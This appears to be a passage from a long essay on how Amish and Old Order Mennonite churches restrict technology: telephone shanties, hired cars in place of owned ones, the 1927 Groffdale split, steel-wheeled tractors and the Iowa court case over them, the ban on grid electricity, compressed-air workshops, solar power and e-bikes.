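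Some cases were harder to judge. An Amish tenant who rented a farm with a telephone would usually ask the owner to remove it. But one owner installed a telephone two months before his Amish tenant moved in, and many people suspected that the tenant had asked for it.

Business owners had the most trouble. One member reportedly kept a telephone in an outside toilet near his feed mill until the church disciplined him. Another, who ran a large limestone quarry, had one in a small shack near his office, listed under an employee's name. After some time the listing changed to the quarry owner's name, which reportedly caused a serious disciplinary problem, although the church had not excommunicated him by the time Kollmorgen wrote.

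Both men had kept the telephone out of the house, but that was not enough. In 1940, whose telephone it was apparently mattered at least as much as where it was. The quarry owner's church evidently distinguished between a telephone billed to an employee and one billed to the owner, even in the same shack.

The churches later accepted something close to what the feed-mill owner had tried. LancasterHistory, the county's historical society, attributes the change to the demands of business. It says the resulting "community phones" are kept in a shanty at the end of a farm lane or in a barn, "but never in the home". Invention & Technology says they are for emergencies only. If that was ever the general rule, it no longer describes most communities, since Amish America lists calls to customers, to relatives in distant settlements and to drivers hired for longer trips.

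A typical shanty looks like a ticket booth. It contains a telephone, a directory, pen and paper, and a log in which callers write down their calls so the families can divide the bill at the end of the month. Nearly all Amish telephone users have voicemail, according to Amish America.

The older practice of using public telephones depended on somebody else continuing to provide them. In St. Mary's County, Maryland, Amish and Old Order Mennonite families relied on pay phones until the telephone companies began removing more than a thousand a year across the state because other people had switched to mobile phones. By 2006 the families had built at least twelve private booths, in the woods, behind barns and in a former chicken coop. The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* describes one that several Mennonite families made from a scrapped oil tank. It was nearly eight feet tall and padlocked, with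 no house in sight.

These families had gone from using a telephone company's equipment to running their own, and they made rules for it. The rules barred building a booth too close to a house or fitting it with an amplified ringer, because either would in effect have made it a house telephone. "Nobody actually has a phone," said Irvin Gehman, a buggy maker who shared one. "But everyone has the convenience of having one they can use."

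### Distance, sharing and delay

The telephone in a shanty is an ordinary telephone, but its location affects how much trouble it is to use, who knows about the call, and whether anyone answers.

When the telephone is kept away from the house, people have to walk to make a call. An Amish bishop in Maryland walked half a mile through the woods to phone and ask after his mother, who was in hospital with cancer. The walk is the same for a trivial call as for an important one, so people are likely to give up the trivial ones first. Amish America says that distance discourages unnecessary calls, which is plausible, but it gives no counts. A distant telephone also cannot interrupt a meal or a conversation if nobody at home can hear it, which is why the Maryland rule about ringers matters as much as the rule about location.

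The party line that caused the Amish quarrel was also shared, but a shanty keeps conversations more private while making the habit of calling more visible. On a party line, each household had its own receiver, so people could talk at any hour and listen in without being seen. In a shanty, one person calls at a time, behind a closed door. The neighbours cannot hear the conversation, but they can see who is in the booth, they may be waiting for a turn, and they can read the log.

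*Not An Outhouse*, by David Arment, describes phone shacks in northern Indiana where each family has an extension on the answering machine. A caller leaves a message, and the family collects it and calls back later. This delay lets the household decide when to deal with the outside world, while customers can still place orders.

Voicemail also makes a distant telephone much more useful, because without it a shared telephone is useful mainly for outgoing calls. This may be why some Amish people in Maryland disapproved of voicemail. A reader of Arment's article described an Amish community whose telephone had no answering machine and was about two miles from the home of a family she knew. Mark, an Amish church member from Holmes County, Ohio, replied that "two miles is a long way in an emergency."

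His own telephone is in a storage building about fifteen yards from his back door. It has voicemail, call waiting, caller ID and unlimited calls, and his family can often hear it ring. He says that most Old Order families in his area either have their own telephone or share one with a neighbour. Members of a stricter Amish church nearby, who are not allowed to have telephones, used to borrow his. So his household follows the rule against a telephone in the house, but has very little of the distance, sharing or delay that made the rule effective elsewhere.

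The Amish in Belle Center, Ohio, do nearly the opposite. According to another of Arment's readers, each family there may have one landline inside the house, but without voicemail, caller ID, call waiting or extension telephones. A family with a business may have a second telephone for it, on a separate line that the family pays for. These rules limit what the telephone can do but allow it in the house, where it can interrupt dinner and where most other Amish churches would least want it.

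Rules about location also assume that a telephone stays in one place. Mobile phones do not, and the assumption had begun to fail even in Holmes County's phone sheds. Mark wrote that more and more families were using portable "black box" telephones. A friend whose wife was close to giving birth carried theirs into the house every morning.

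## Cars and tractors: use without ownership, and steel wheels

A church could make a telephone less disruptive by moving it to the end of the lane, but keeping a car there would not reduce how far its owner could travel. Most Old Order churches therefore restrict car ownership and driving. Baptised members may pay someone else for a ride, but they face excommunication if they buy and drive a car.

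### What changes when the car is your own

Kollmorgen found that the Amish of Lancaster County already followed this rule in 1940. They could hire a car and driver for special trips or in emergencies, but not for pleasure, and they travelled by bus and train. The ban on ownership also covered farm trucks, so a dairy farmer either took his milk to the station by horse or paid a trucker.

The Amish had refused cars when they were expensive, unreliable and mostly a luxury, and some members still said that owning one made a person proud. By 1940 their farming neighbours considered cars a necessity, and the Amish had a newer argument: "What will happen to our young people if we get machines?" A teenager with a buggy could reach a pool hall or a cinema, but if he went often, somebody would notice, because his parents, the ministers and the bishop used the same roads.

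Cars also affected where people lived. Kollmorgen observed that members of horse-and-buggy churches competed for land in the middle of their settlements, which pushed up its price. Members of car-driving churches tended to sell that land and move to the edge of the settlement or beyond, since they could still drive to church and their friends. He gives no counts, and people who wanted cars may have wanted to live farther out anyway. But he was an outsider comparing neighbouring churches and had no rule of his own to defend, and he describes the pattern the Amish feared.

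The ban caused hardship. Relatives at opposite ends of the settlement lived 20 to 25 miles apart. Hard-surfaced roads could ruin a fast horse in 12 to 18 months, and replacing it cost $100 to $200. Cars sometimes hit buggies and killed the people in them. Families often hired cars to visit relatives, which suggests that the rule allowing hired cars only for special trips and emergencies was already loose.

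A hired ride provides transport without much of what comes with owning a car. An owner can leave alone at any time, and each extra trip costs him little. A passenger has to find a driver, agree a time and pay for each trip, which limits travel much like the walk to a telephone shanty limits calls. Riding in a hired van brings little status, whatever its make. A seventeen-year-old cannot go out in one at midnight without the driver knowing where he went. Because members still travel to worship and to their neighbours by buggy, the congregation has to live close together.

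*The Functionalist Problem in Kraybill's Riddle of Amish Culture* (Billig and Zook, 2017) quotes a passage in which Donald Kraybill calls this arrangement "the car deal". Kraybill writes that van travel brings people together and that Amish businesses could no longer survive without motor vehicles. This use goes well beyond hiring a car in an emergency. During working hours, a builder whose crew leaves in a hired van every morning has most of the benefits of owning a truck. The rule probably matters most to him in the evenings and on Sundays, when he sees his family and his church.

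### The cup at Groffdale

Jonas Martin, the Mennonite bishop who had let lay members keep their telephones in 1907, refused to let them have cars. Kraybill and Hurd (2006), in *Horse-and-Buggy Mennonites*, trace the dispute to 1910, when Eli Zimmerman of Martindale, a village in Lancaster County, mounted a one-cylinder engine on a spring wagon. Zimmerman later bought a real car, and the church excommunicated him. Martin preached that cars showed a "high and haughty" spirit, and cited a verse from Luke which says that what people esteem highly is an abomination to God. He may have objected more to cars than to telephones because the whole congregation would see a member's car but not the telephone in his kitchen.

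By the late 1910s some members were buying cars anyway, and on Sundays more and more cars were parked in churchyards meant for horses. Out of courtesy to the old bishop, the members who wanted cars waited until he died in 1925 to press for a change. Moses Horning, his assistant since 1914, then took charge. Horning had a more favorable view of cars, and when these members pressed him, he approved them.

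On a Sunday in May 1927, Horning offered the communion wine at the Groffdale meetinghouse, and half the congregation refused it, which amounted to declaring publicly that the church was no longer in unity. Horning was a permissive bishop, and the members he lost opposed the change. In the later dispute over refrigerators in northern Indiana, members who wanted a change prevailed over a conservative bishop.

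The county's Old Order Mennonites had about 1,000 adult members, and the Deseret News reports that they split almost exactly in half. (The number of dissenters is fifty in the publisher's description of Kraybill and Hurd's book, but about five hundred in the book.) Horning's side kept the name Weaverland Conference. The others followed Joseph Wenger, a preacher at Groffdale who became their bishop after the division, and formed the Groffdale Conference, or Wenger Mennonites.

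People remember the 1927 division as "the peaceful split". Nobody fought over property, whereas after the division of 1893 the larger Mennonite body had locked Martin's followers out of several meetinghouses, and feelings at Groffdale were so strong that people dug up seven bodies and reburied them in the new Old Order cemetery. About seventy-five years after the 1927 split, the two churches were still sharing five meetinghouses on alternate Sundays. The Hornings parked their cars in the sheds where the Wengers had tied their horses the week before, and one tourist concluded that the whole congregation had switched from buggies to cars in a week.

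### Two churches after the car

The Mennonites who accepted cars tried to restrict them. Kollmorgen describes how several Old Order Mennonite groups in Lancaster County loosened their rules in stages, with some variation. At first they allowed only open cars without ornament and forbade driving for pleasure. Next they accepted closed cars if the owner painted the polished nickel black. Then they dropped the paint requirement and became more tolerant of pleasure trips. By 1940 most of these groups used cars much as other people did, and their members liked to take long trips and vacations.

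Requiring black paint might address the concern about pride, but it did not limit how far a car could go. The rule against pleasure driving did address distance, but a minister who saw a member driving could not tell whether the trip was for pleasure.

The Weaverland church did not dissolve, however. Third Way Cafe's *Weaverland Mennonites* still gives the church's nickname as "Black Bumper" and says its members worship in spartan meetinghouses, dress plainly and run an aid plan for families who suffer accidents, disasters or long illnesses. Whatever else the car changed, it evidently did not destroy mutual help.

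The Wengers numbered 24,929 people in nine states in 2022, according to the Young Center. For about fifty years after the split the Hornings kept pace with them, but since the early 1980s the car-driving church has grown more slowly. One reason, Kraybill told the Deseret News, is that cars make it easier to go into business. Children are less useful to a business than to a farm, he said, so families shrink. By this account, cars slowed growth indirectly, an effect quite different from the one Martin preached against.

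Wenger members usually talk about keeping people together. "Cars seem to, I think, spread families around," said Ivan Martin, a wood shop owner in Penn Yan, New York, who had moved there from Pennsylvania in 1977. Many others have made similar moves because farmland in Lancaster County is scarce and expensive. Between 1968 and 1998, 45 per cent of the families in one congregation there moved to other states. The buggy has not kept Wenger families in one county, but it does require those who leave to settle near one another. A conference of ministers, which meets in Lancaster County twice a year, keeps the rules nearly the same everywhere.

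Ben Martin, a Wenger bishop, gave the Deseret News a reason why his people moved away while the Amish stayed and opened shops. He said the Wengers are allowed to farm with tractors, while the Amish are limited to horses and mules and cannot produce as much. If he is right, the tractors that the Wengers accepted caused some of the scattering they had expected from cars, which they refused.

### Tractors that stay at the barn

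In 1940 an Amish farmer in Lancaster County could own a tractor and, with it parked, use its engine to drive other machines by belt, but he could not use it to pull implements in the field. Amish America's *Why do Amish restrict tractor use?* says that some Amish farmers still keep a tractor for jobs around the barn, such as filling a silo, and that the churches that allow tractors for fieldwork are generally New Order.

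Kollmorgen dates the field ban only to "decades ago", when tractors were too large for small fields. The Amish argued that a tractor packed the soil, missed the corners, wasted land at the margins, cost a great deal and lost value faster than a horse. Amish America quotes two more objections from the sociologist John Hostetler: "They don't make manure" and "They ruin the land." The soil argument had some support, since Amish farmers who bought land from outsiders noticed that it became easier to work after the third year. By 1940 smaller and better tractors had made most of these objections obsolete, but the rule stayed. Amish America gives a reason that applied even to better tractors: a man who gets comfortable driving a tractor may soon want to drive a car.

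The ban put Amish farmers under pressure. Neighbours with tractors had begun to rent extra farms, and the growing Amish population needed that land. Many younger men apparently wanted tractors. Some Amish farmers asked neighbours to plough for them. One rented his tenant house to a man who owned a tractor, and people alleged that this tractor then did much of the work on the Amishman's fields.

The churches sometimes ruled on farm machinery too late. Kraybill, quoted by Billig and Zook, says the Lancaster County division of 1966 began when bishops tried to remove several pieces of farm equipment that some districts had been using for ten years. He concludes that a church has to ban a questionable practice before it spreads.

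### Why Wenger tractors have steel wheels

As church member Eli Zimmerman explained it, the Wenger church had decided that members could farm with tractors as long as they refitted them with steel wheels, and it would bar anyone who drove a tractor without them. The practice went back at least forty years, according to Justice Mansfield's (2012) summary of his explanation in the Iowa Supreme Court opinion *Mitchell Cnty. v. Zimmerman*.

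A steel wheel with cleats (raised metal bars) grips soil well enough for a tractor to pull modern machinery, but without an air-filled tyre the ride is rough on roads. Amish America's *Wheels of steel (and destruction), and an Amish burglary video* says that the driver feels "every pebble". A farmer will put up with that to reach another field or take vegetables to market, but he is unlikely to drive a steel-wheeled tractor to his cousin's house when he has a buggy.

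At a hearing in Howard County, Iowa, a sociologist from Elizabethtown College said the church expected that members with rubber tyres would start using tractors for transport and then move on to cars, which would break up the community (Religion Clause, *Road Protection Law Would Infringe Mennonites' Religious Beliefs*, 2009). Zimmerman added that the rule keeps farms small. He did not explain how, but a farmer who dreads driving on the road is presumably less inclined to rent fields ten miles away, as the tractor farmers of 1940 had begun to do.

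Steel wheels also avoid the difficulty that the car-driving churches had with pleasure trips. They make every trip unpleasant, so only necessary trips seem worth taking, and nobody has to ask a farmer why he is on the road. The wheels are also easy to check, since anyone can see and hear them.

As with cars, the rule allows hiring. A member may pay someone with a rubber-tyred tractor to haul his wagons to market, though Zimmerman said this caused "a lot of inconveniences".

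Over the years the farmers have made the cleats wider and mounted them on rubber belts to reduce damage to the roads. Zimmerman said that steel still has to touch the road surface. The belts may also soften the ride. If so, the wheels still follow the rule but serve its purpose less well.

### Concrete roads in Iowa

Steel cleats wear down roads, and people who had no part in making the rule help pay for the repairs. In Mitchell County, Iowa, this caused little trouble until 2009, when the county began a $9 million project to cover its old roads with concrete. Officials said steel wheels cracked the new surface and scraped off its paint. That September the county banned steel wheels from hard-surfaced roads, with penalties of up to $500 or 30 days in jail. State law already restricted them, but the fine was only $10.

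According to the *Proceedings of the Board of Supervisors of Mitchell County, Iowa* (2009), the farmers offered at an October meeting to deposit $25,000 for any damage over the next sixty days, while they finished the harvest, if the county suspended the ban. After that, they would begin to discuss changing from steel cleats to rubber ones. The county engineer replied that $25,000 would not cover much, and the board wanted a final date for the change. The farmers conferred in private and returned with a letter in which they agreed to obey the ban, even if that kept them from harvesting their crops or selling at the produce auction.

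They probably could not promise a date. Someone at the meeting explained that they would have to take the matter to their bishop, and the rule belonged to a conference with congregations in nine states.

At the same meeting a mediator asked how the wheels affected their religion. According to the minutes, an unnamed speaker answered that steel wheels were "a tradition and not part of their religion". The county later disputed in court that the wheels were a protected religious practice. Eli Zimmerman testified that they were a religious practice and a church rule, and cited the verse in Romans about not conforming to the world. His testimony conflicts less with the answer in the minutes than it seems to, since the vow covers traditional rules as well as scriptural ones. The lower court accepted that steel wheels were a matter of religious conviction.

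In February 2010 the county cited another member, Matthew Zimmerman, for driving a steel-cleated Massey Ferguson. That August it raised its fines to a minimum of $250, according to Religion Clause's *Iowa County Raises Fines On Mennonites' Steel Wheel Tractors* (2010). In 2012 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled for Zimmerman in what Mansfield called a close case. The court found that the ordinance contained exemptions that did not fit its purpose of protecting roads, and that the county could have protected them less restrictively.

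The ruling did not give the church a lasting right to use the roads. *Steel Wheels Keep on Turning*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, noted that the county could probably rewrite its ordinance and still keep steel wheels off the roads. The county did rewrite it, and Mennonite World Review's *Iowa steel wheels issues persist* reports that sheriff's deputies later received orders to enforce the state law and ticketed another farmer. In neighbouring Howard County, the two sides settled. The Drive's *Steel Wheels on Tractors Help the Amish and Mennonites Avoid Temptation* says their 2010 agreement set aside a small fund for road damage, much like the offer Mitchell County had turned down.

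### Rubber tyres in Kansas and Ontario

The Amish of Garnett, Kansas, a settlement of three districts founded in 1903, drive tractors to town during the week, which is what the Wengers were trying to prevent. Burke describes tractors everywhere in *A Visit to the Amish at Garnett, Kansas (26 Photos)*, though he believes people take buggies to church on Sunday. Many of the tractors pull trailers made from old pickup beds, and one had a box on the back, apparently for passengers or shopping. Several still had their winter covers, which direct engine heat back towards the driver, and one seemed to have its own garage.

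In the comments under Burke's article, the man who runs the site writes that Amish people in the region have said they use tractors because summer heat is hard on horses and the soil is hard to work. A settlement at Clarita, Oklahoma, adopted steel-wheeled tractors in 1994 and gave the soil as its reason. He adds that a practical justification may be useful to a group that already wants a technology. Neither reason explains the use of tractors for shopping trips.

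Garnett therefore supports the first half of the Wengers' prediction. Amish America likewise notes that people use their buggies less in the few Amish communities with rubber-tyred tractors. But the second half, that cars would follow, has not happened at Garnett, where members have apparently stopped at tractors. A tractor pulling a truck bed does many of a car's jobs, though more slowly.

The Old Order Mennonites of Ontario are stronger evidence against the prediction. Kraybill and Hurd mention that this group allows rubber tyres on tractors, and that its ministers and the Wengers' preach in one another's churches. The Young Center counted 8,577 people in the Ontario church in 2025, and they still travelled by horse and buggy. Rubber tyres may make the next step easier, but this church has accepted them and kept its buggies.

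### The charge of hypocrisy

The neighbours who complained to Kollmorgen about lending their telephones also complained that Amish people asked them for car rides to town and a few hours' ploughing with their tractors.

A critic can go further and say that the Amish keep the convenience of cars while enjoying the satisfaction of not owning any. If cars scatter families, an Amish builder is paying his driver to live with a harm that the builder's own church refuses. If everyone followed the Amish rule, there would be no drivers to hire. The exceptions also favour people with money, and they have grown as businesses needed them.

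The usual reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that the rule concerns what a car does to a community, not the car itself. Amish passengers ride openly, under a rule that permits it, so they aren't secretly breaking a standard they profess. The church doesn't tell outsiders to give up their cars, and the driver would presumably own one anyway. It wants its own members to live near one another, and hiring a van mostly doesn't change that. The reply fits less well with leaders such as Jonas Martin, who preached against the car as an abomination. But even he was attacking pride, and a passenger has less to be proud of than an owner.

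Billig, an anthropologist, and Zook, who was raised Amish, make a more serious objection, to Kraybill rather than to the Amish. They point out that Kraybill explains both the ban on owning cars and the hiring of cars by their benefits to the community. They ask whether any Amish decision could count as a mistake under such an account. They would look instead at history and power, such as who was quarrelling with whom and which rival church had just accepted the device.

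Members who inherit a rule may well look for its benefits afterwards, and the history of these rules gives that view some support. To defend the ban on cars, the Amish cited pride at first and worry about the young later, and the ban on tractors lasted longer than most of the arguments for it. But some claims about social effects have substance. Kollmorgen saw car-driving churches spread outwards decades before Kraybill wrote, and the Wengers' prediction about rubber tyres was specific enough to test and turned out partly wrong.

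The neighbours could also use this reply to make a better complaint. If the ban on ownership is based on its effects, it should also cover any arrangement that produces the same effects. A ride to the hospital clearly doesn't. But when a tenant's tractor worked a farmer's fields, the land got the same machine ploughing as it would have if the farmer had owned the tractor.

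## Electricity: from the ban on the public grid to batteries and solar panels

Electricity raises the same difficulty as the tenant's tractor, but on a larger scale. Most Amish churches forbid members to connect to the public grid, but many let them generate their own power. For decades that power was weak, noisy or awkward to use, so the ban kept many appliances out of Amish houses. Today a family with enough solar panels and lithium batteries could run almost any appliance without connecting to the grid.

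### A socket in every room

The Old Order Amish banned connections to the grid over ten years, starting in 1920, according to Geauga County Maple Leaf's *Glimpse of Yesteryear* (2014). They kept their batteries, which they had used since the beginning of the century, according to Donald Kraybill in PRISM's *Tradition and flexibility*. The churches therefore never banned all electricity, only electricity from the grid.

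In Lancaster County the ruling came about ten years after a fifth of the Amish left in the dispute over telephones and shunning. The church they formed accepted electricity, according to MAP Ministry, and the Beachy Amish did the same soon after 1927, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project. A power line to a farmhouse became a sign that its owners belonged to one of the more liberal churches. Billig and Zook advise looking for rivalry behind Amish rules. Rivalry may have played a part here, but the dates do not show whether Lancaster's leaders were reacting to the church that had split off.

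Few American farms had a power line in 1920, so most Amish families could obey the new rule without changing anything. Amish leaders also had much less experience with wired houses than they'd had with party lines when they banned the telephone.

Nolt explains that the Amish object to the public electricity supply, not to electricity itself. The public supply never runs out and reaches every room, so a family with sockets in the walls has in effect agreed to each new appliance before it is invented. Amish churches prefer to decide first whether a thing is worth having and then find a way to power it, with a battery for a clock, naphtha gas for a lamp or propane for a refrigerator. Because each appliance needs its own power source, the family and the church have a chance to refuse each one.

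A power line also ties the household to an outside supplier. According to Ems, Amish people ask whether a technology will let companies and governments reach into the community. Doing without electricity affects family life too. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Amish go solar* says that people with no light or central heating in their bedrooms have to spend the evening together.

All of these explanations come from the past twenty years. The leaders who banned grid electricity around 1920 could not have been thinking of television or the internet, and radio broadcasting was only beginning. The ban proved more useful than they could have foreseen, because the appliances that later churches most wanted to keep out needed electricity.

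### Power that can only push, turn or burn

Amish workshops still needed machines, and many churches let them use diesel engines. On The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes a furniture workshop full of power saws, sanders and planers, with a single electric bulb. A diesel engine the size of a dump truck stood behind the building. Make's *Amish Hackers and Early Adopters* quotes his explanation of the system. The engine drives a compressor, which pumps air into a large tank. Pipes and hoses carry the compressed air to each tool, where it turns a small motor. The system also has a pneumatic switch, and the Amish call it "Amish electricity".

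Hydraulic tools work similarly, using oil instead of air. Oil hardly compresses, so a hydraulic pump can deliver a slow, very strong push, which suits presses and metal benders. Tenner describes Amish mechanics who buy ordinary machinery and refit it to run on diesel-powered pumps and compressors. He says the refitted machines often use less energy than electric motors would. That is hard to believe of the ones that run on compressed air, because a compressor loses much of the engine's work as heat.

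The Amish also preferred compressed air and hydraulic power because neither could run electronics. A minister joked to Wetmore that nobody had yet worked out how to run a television "with an air compressor", according to Peaceful Societies. Air and hydraulic power could drive saws, drills and presses, so a church could allow them in workshops without having to list forbidden electronics.

Bottled gas did much the same for the house. Propane and naphtha can fuel stoves, heaters and lamps, and a small gas flame can power a refrigerator. Amish Heritage describes propane lamps in Lancaster County homes, some mounted on a tank with wheels. Gas made Amish kitchens more comfortable without changing the ban on grid electricity. Churches could still object to particular appliances, as some leaders in northern Indiana did to kerosene refrigerators.

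### Batteries and the inverter

A 12-volt battery, like the one in a car, can run a flashlight, a buggy's lights or a small motor. One family in Lancaster County had battery-powered windshield wipers on a buggy, according to Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013). For a long time, people couldn't do much more with these batteries because a car battery stores less than one kilowatt-hour of energy, while a typical American household uses more than thirty a day. Ordinary American appliances also need alternating current at about 110 volts, and a battery supplies direct current at 12.

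Many owners charged their batteries with a diesel generator, but around Yoder, Kansas, a local auto parts shop did a fair amount of business charging them overnight. The shop was presumably on the grid, in which case its Amish customers were using public power at home through their batteries.

An inverter turns a battery's direct current into alternating current at household voltage. Tenner writes that by 2005 bishops had generally permitted inverters in shops so that owners could run cash registers and typewriters. Some owners still used separate sources of power and light for different jobs. Ems mentions an Amish shopkeeper in Iowa who ran his refrigerator from a gasoline engine and his cash register from a solar panel, and lit the store through skylights.

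But an inverter that can run a cash register can also run a television or a computer, a danger that Peaceful Societies mentions. A workshop on compressed air could not power a television. Once a workshop has an inverter, the church needs a rule against televisions and someone to notice if a member breaks it. That is probably why the permission applied to shops, since Amish churches are stricter about the home.

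### A metal shop in Chester County

Compass Ironworks, in Chester County, Pennsylvania, makes stairs, gates, fences and bulletproof barriers. Its owner, Amos Glick, is Amish, and so are most of his workers. In 2025, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Amish ironworkers in Chester County adapt to modern technology* described how the shop gets its power and how much this had changed in ten years.

Ten years earlier, the shop had a collection of second-hand machines with the wires taken out. The workers powered them with small solar arrays, vehicle batteries, springs and burners that could run on cooking oil. Glick has since invested profits and bank loans in a more orderly system. A central generator burns oil to recharge the shop's batteries and to power its compressed-air and hydraulic tools. A network of batteries from Makita, the power-tool company, supplies LED lights and cordless tools at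 24 volts and 110 amps. Fixed pipes carry bottled propane to a bus-sized finishing oven that heats to 400 degrees.

Watts are volts multiplied by amps. If the battery network can deliver at most 110 amps, its limit is about 2,600 watts, less than two American electric kettles use. A modern American house can commonly draw ten to twenty times as much from the grid. Glick's shop needs so little electricity because the batteries power only the lighter work, while gas provides the heat, and air and oil provide the force.

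The crew has adapted its machines. A hammer designed for steam pressure now runs on compressed air, and a machine for bending scrolls has hydraulics and a battery-powered operating system. The workers added a larger gearbox and a flywheel, a heavy wheel that stores energy as it spins, to a machine that shapes the ends of bars. An aluminium bar now needs only one heating instead of three. They also use a battery and hydraulics to run a computerised German machine for twisting wrought iron.

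The ban on the grid does not seem to prevent this shop from doing any particular job. The conversions take time and money, though Glick thinks having to adapt makes his workers more inventive. The shop still depends on outsiders, since it buys fuel, Japanese batteries and European machines, and borrows from a bank in Lancaster. But Glick can change suppliers or put off a purchase, which he could hardly do if he relied on the only power line on the road. The shop is therefore more independent than it would be on the grid, though less so than the phrase "off the grid" suggests.

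### Solar panels, settlement by settlement

Solar power came to the Amish through small installations. Wellspring Components, an Old Order Amish company near Shipshewana, Indiana, began as a buggy repair shop. According to Anabaptist World's *Amish embrace solar power*, it started selling solar equipment about 27 years ago, installing single panels to run well pumps or refrigerators. A panel and a battery cost more than $1,000 then, but the same equipment now costs $150.

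In Lancaster County, Ben Zook, who grew up Amish, decided in about 2001 to sell solar panels instead of making cabinets. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his business had doubled in a year, mostly because of Amish customers (*Amish turn to solar power for electricity*, 2008). Kraybill called solar "God's grid" in the same article. A solar panel meets the objection to outside suppliers better than a diesel engine does because it needs no fuel deliveries.

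Estimates of how many families have solar power are local and rough. Farm Progress' *Look to Amish for good idea on solar power* repeats an older NPR figure that 80 per cent of Amish families in Holmes County, Ohio, use it. Mark Horst, an installer near Yoder, Kansas, told Anabaptist World that about half the Amish households around him have solar power, and that nearly all of them have added it since about 2015. He partly credits the local bishop. Panels are common in much of northern Indiana, but almost no Amish groups use them around Berne, also in Indiana. McDowell News' *Beyond the Barn* cites Young Center research that lists home solar installation as a growing Amish occupation. According to Amish Heritage, some Amish groups use no electrical power of any kind, and a few are connected to the grid.

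Strict families will go to great lengths to avoid even a little electricity. Sugar Grove Township in Pennsylvania required properties next to its sewer system to connect to it, and one Old Order family would have to install an electric grinder pump to comply. ABA Journal's *Amish family ordered by state appellate court to use electric sewer pump* reports that the family lost in the trial court and again on appeal, before a divided panel. The Iowa court had sided with the Mennonite farmer over steel wheels, but the Pennsylvania judges accepted that electric service was the least intrusive way to connect the house.

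### Batteries on bicycles

Charging electric bicycles is a popular use of solar power in Holmes County. An e-bike's battery holds roughly half a kilowatt-hour, which one large panel can replace in a few hours of good sun. Jalopnik's *Some Amish Communities Are Adopting E-Bikes Instead Of Horses* gives the top assisted speed as 20 or 28 miles an hour, depending on the type of e-bike. Buggies travel at 10 or 12 miles an hour. In Electrek's *Believe it or not, more Amish than ever are switching to electric* (2025), David Mullet, an Old Order church member who sells e-bikes in Holmes County, recommends them as faster and easier than horses.

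Like a car owner, an e-bike rider can leave alone at any time, without harnessing a horse or paying a driver. But an e-bike has a modest range and usually carries one person, and the rider gets wet when it rains. A family still needs a buggy to go to church together. In Your Ohio News' *Hiner, Holmes Commissioners discuss improving e-bike safety*, Hiner, a local official, has the impression that there are fewer buggies on the county's roads than before e-bikes became popular, but he gives no count.

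Riders also have less protection in traffic. In March 2026 Jason Yoder, a 30-year-old Amish man, died in a chain-reaction crash while riding an e-bike on a Holmes County highway. Amish America's *One Month After an Amish Man Was Killed on an E-Bike* says his was not the first serious accident.

Reports conflict on how widely the Amish have accepted e-bikes. Jalopnik says about two-thirds of Amish churches allow them, while Electrek refers to "the few Amish communities" that have begun to use them. Two-thirds seems too high for North America as a whole. Amish America's *Ohio's Amish Country* calls Holmes County the leading Amish community for e-bikes and reports that one brand sold about 10,000 in ten years. It also quotes Nolt, who says very few Amish people in Lancaster County ride bicycles of any kind. In northern Indiana, ordinary bicycles are popular, but e-bikes sell less well than in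 Holmes County, which is hillier.

Lancaster's churches have accepted batteries and solar panels for years, so the power source can hardly be why they object to e-bikes. Nolt calls bicycle riding there one of the "symbolic separators". *Electric bicycles join horse-drawn buggies in Iowa Amish communities* (Swander, 2025) reports that e-bikes appeared in Iowa after a New Order bishop lifted the ban on bicycles. In Fox News' *Amish electric bikes some groups make transportation method fit faith*, a former member named Gingerich says that her community allows no bicycles, with or without a motor, because the English use them, and that the Swartzentruber Amish do not take up such innovations. A church's old rule about bicycles seems to predict whether it accepts e-bikes better than its rule about electricity does.

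### Whether the ban still limits anything

One can tell the history of Amish electricity as a steady retreat from restriction. James Mast, who founded a battery company in Sugarcreek, Ohio, told Anabaptist World that when he began installing solar systems eight years earlier, customers commonly had him hide the light switch in a closet. Most New Order Amish in Holmes County would now accept lights in their houses. Mast said the change "grew gradually," and he doubts any church would have approved a modern 10-kilowatt system if it had arrived all at once.

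Helmuth, an Amish woodworker in Michigan, described a similar change to Michigan Public (2016). His community used to take the electric motor off a new table saw and power it another way. "But slowly we realized that it's just not practical," he said. He added that electricity was becoming more common in Amish communities, especially among families who lived by a trade.

Mast's example also shows how little scarcity remains. In Ohio, 10 kilowatts of solar panels produce roughly 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, averaged over the year, which Ryan Lengacher, a sales manager at Wellspring, gives as the average use of an English household. Winter output is much lower, and storage is expensive, but a family that can afford such a system no longer has less power than its neighbours or needs to start an engine each time. A large battery also makes electricity "always on". When Ems did her interviews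 in 2011 and 2012, Amish electricity was not, and she thought this important because it reminded people to use electricity sparingly and for a purpose.

Solar power poses a further problem for churches that see self-reliance as technology's chief danger. Mast says people buy it mainly to be self-sufficient, and he compares his non-Amish customers to preppers, people who stock up for a disaster. Amish churches want to be independent of the world, but they want their members to depend on one another. A household solar system helps with the first aim but not the second, though the same could be said of a kerosene lamp.

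Amish families still use very little electricity. Lengacher estimates that an Amish household near Shipshewana uses 50 kilowatt-hours a month, a twentieth of the non-Amish average. This is a salesman's round number, but even twice as much would be only a tenth of that average. Families there run a well pump, a refrigerator and a freezer on solar power, light the house with gas, and do without air conditioning. LED lights and computers are acceptable in their businesses but not at home. Around Yoder, many Amish people run lights, sewing machines and a spinner for wet laundry, but not a washing machine.

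These families' solar panels could power much more than they do, but their churches limit what they can run. "Restrictions are more on the loads than the solar systems," Mast said. Some Holmes County churches allow only 12-volt lighting, some allow no electric lights on the main floor, and others have rules about microwaves, dishwashers or air conditioners. The ban on the grid was meant to make the church consider each appliance before anyone could plug it in. The churches still do this, but the ban no longer helps them much.

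The Wenger Mennonites show that a church can limit technology without banning grid electricity. Kraybill and Hurd describe a Wenger kitchen in Lancaster County that has electricity but no microwave, air conditioner or television. The Wengers accepted washing machines and fax machines but refused computers, and they typically keep 95 per cent or more of their young people. But they also have a ministers' conference to keep the rules alike, which the Amish lack, and even that did not prevent the division of 2018.

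The New Order Amish of Lancaster County eventually permitted electricity and divided into electric and non-electric groups, according to Knowledge (XXG). Their community has since died out. According to the introduction to Schrock's *The New Order Amish in Lancaster County*, some members joined other churches or moved away, and a few returned to the Old Order. Electricity may not have been the cause, since the group was small, and most New Order churches in Holmes County accept electric lights and have survived.

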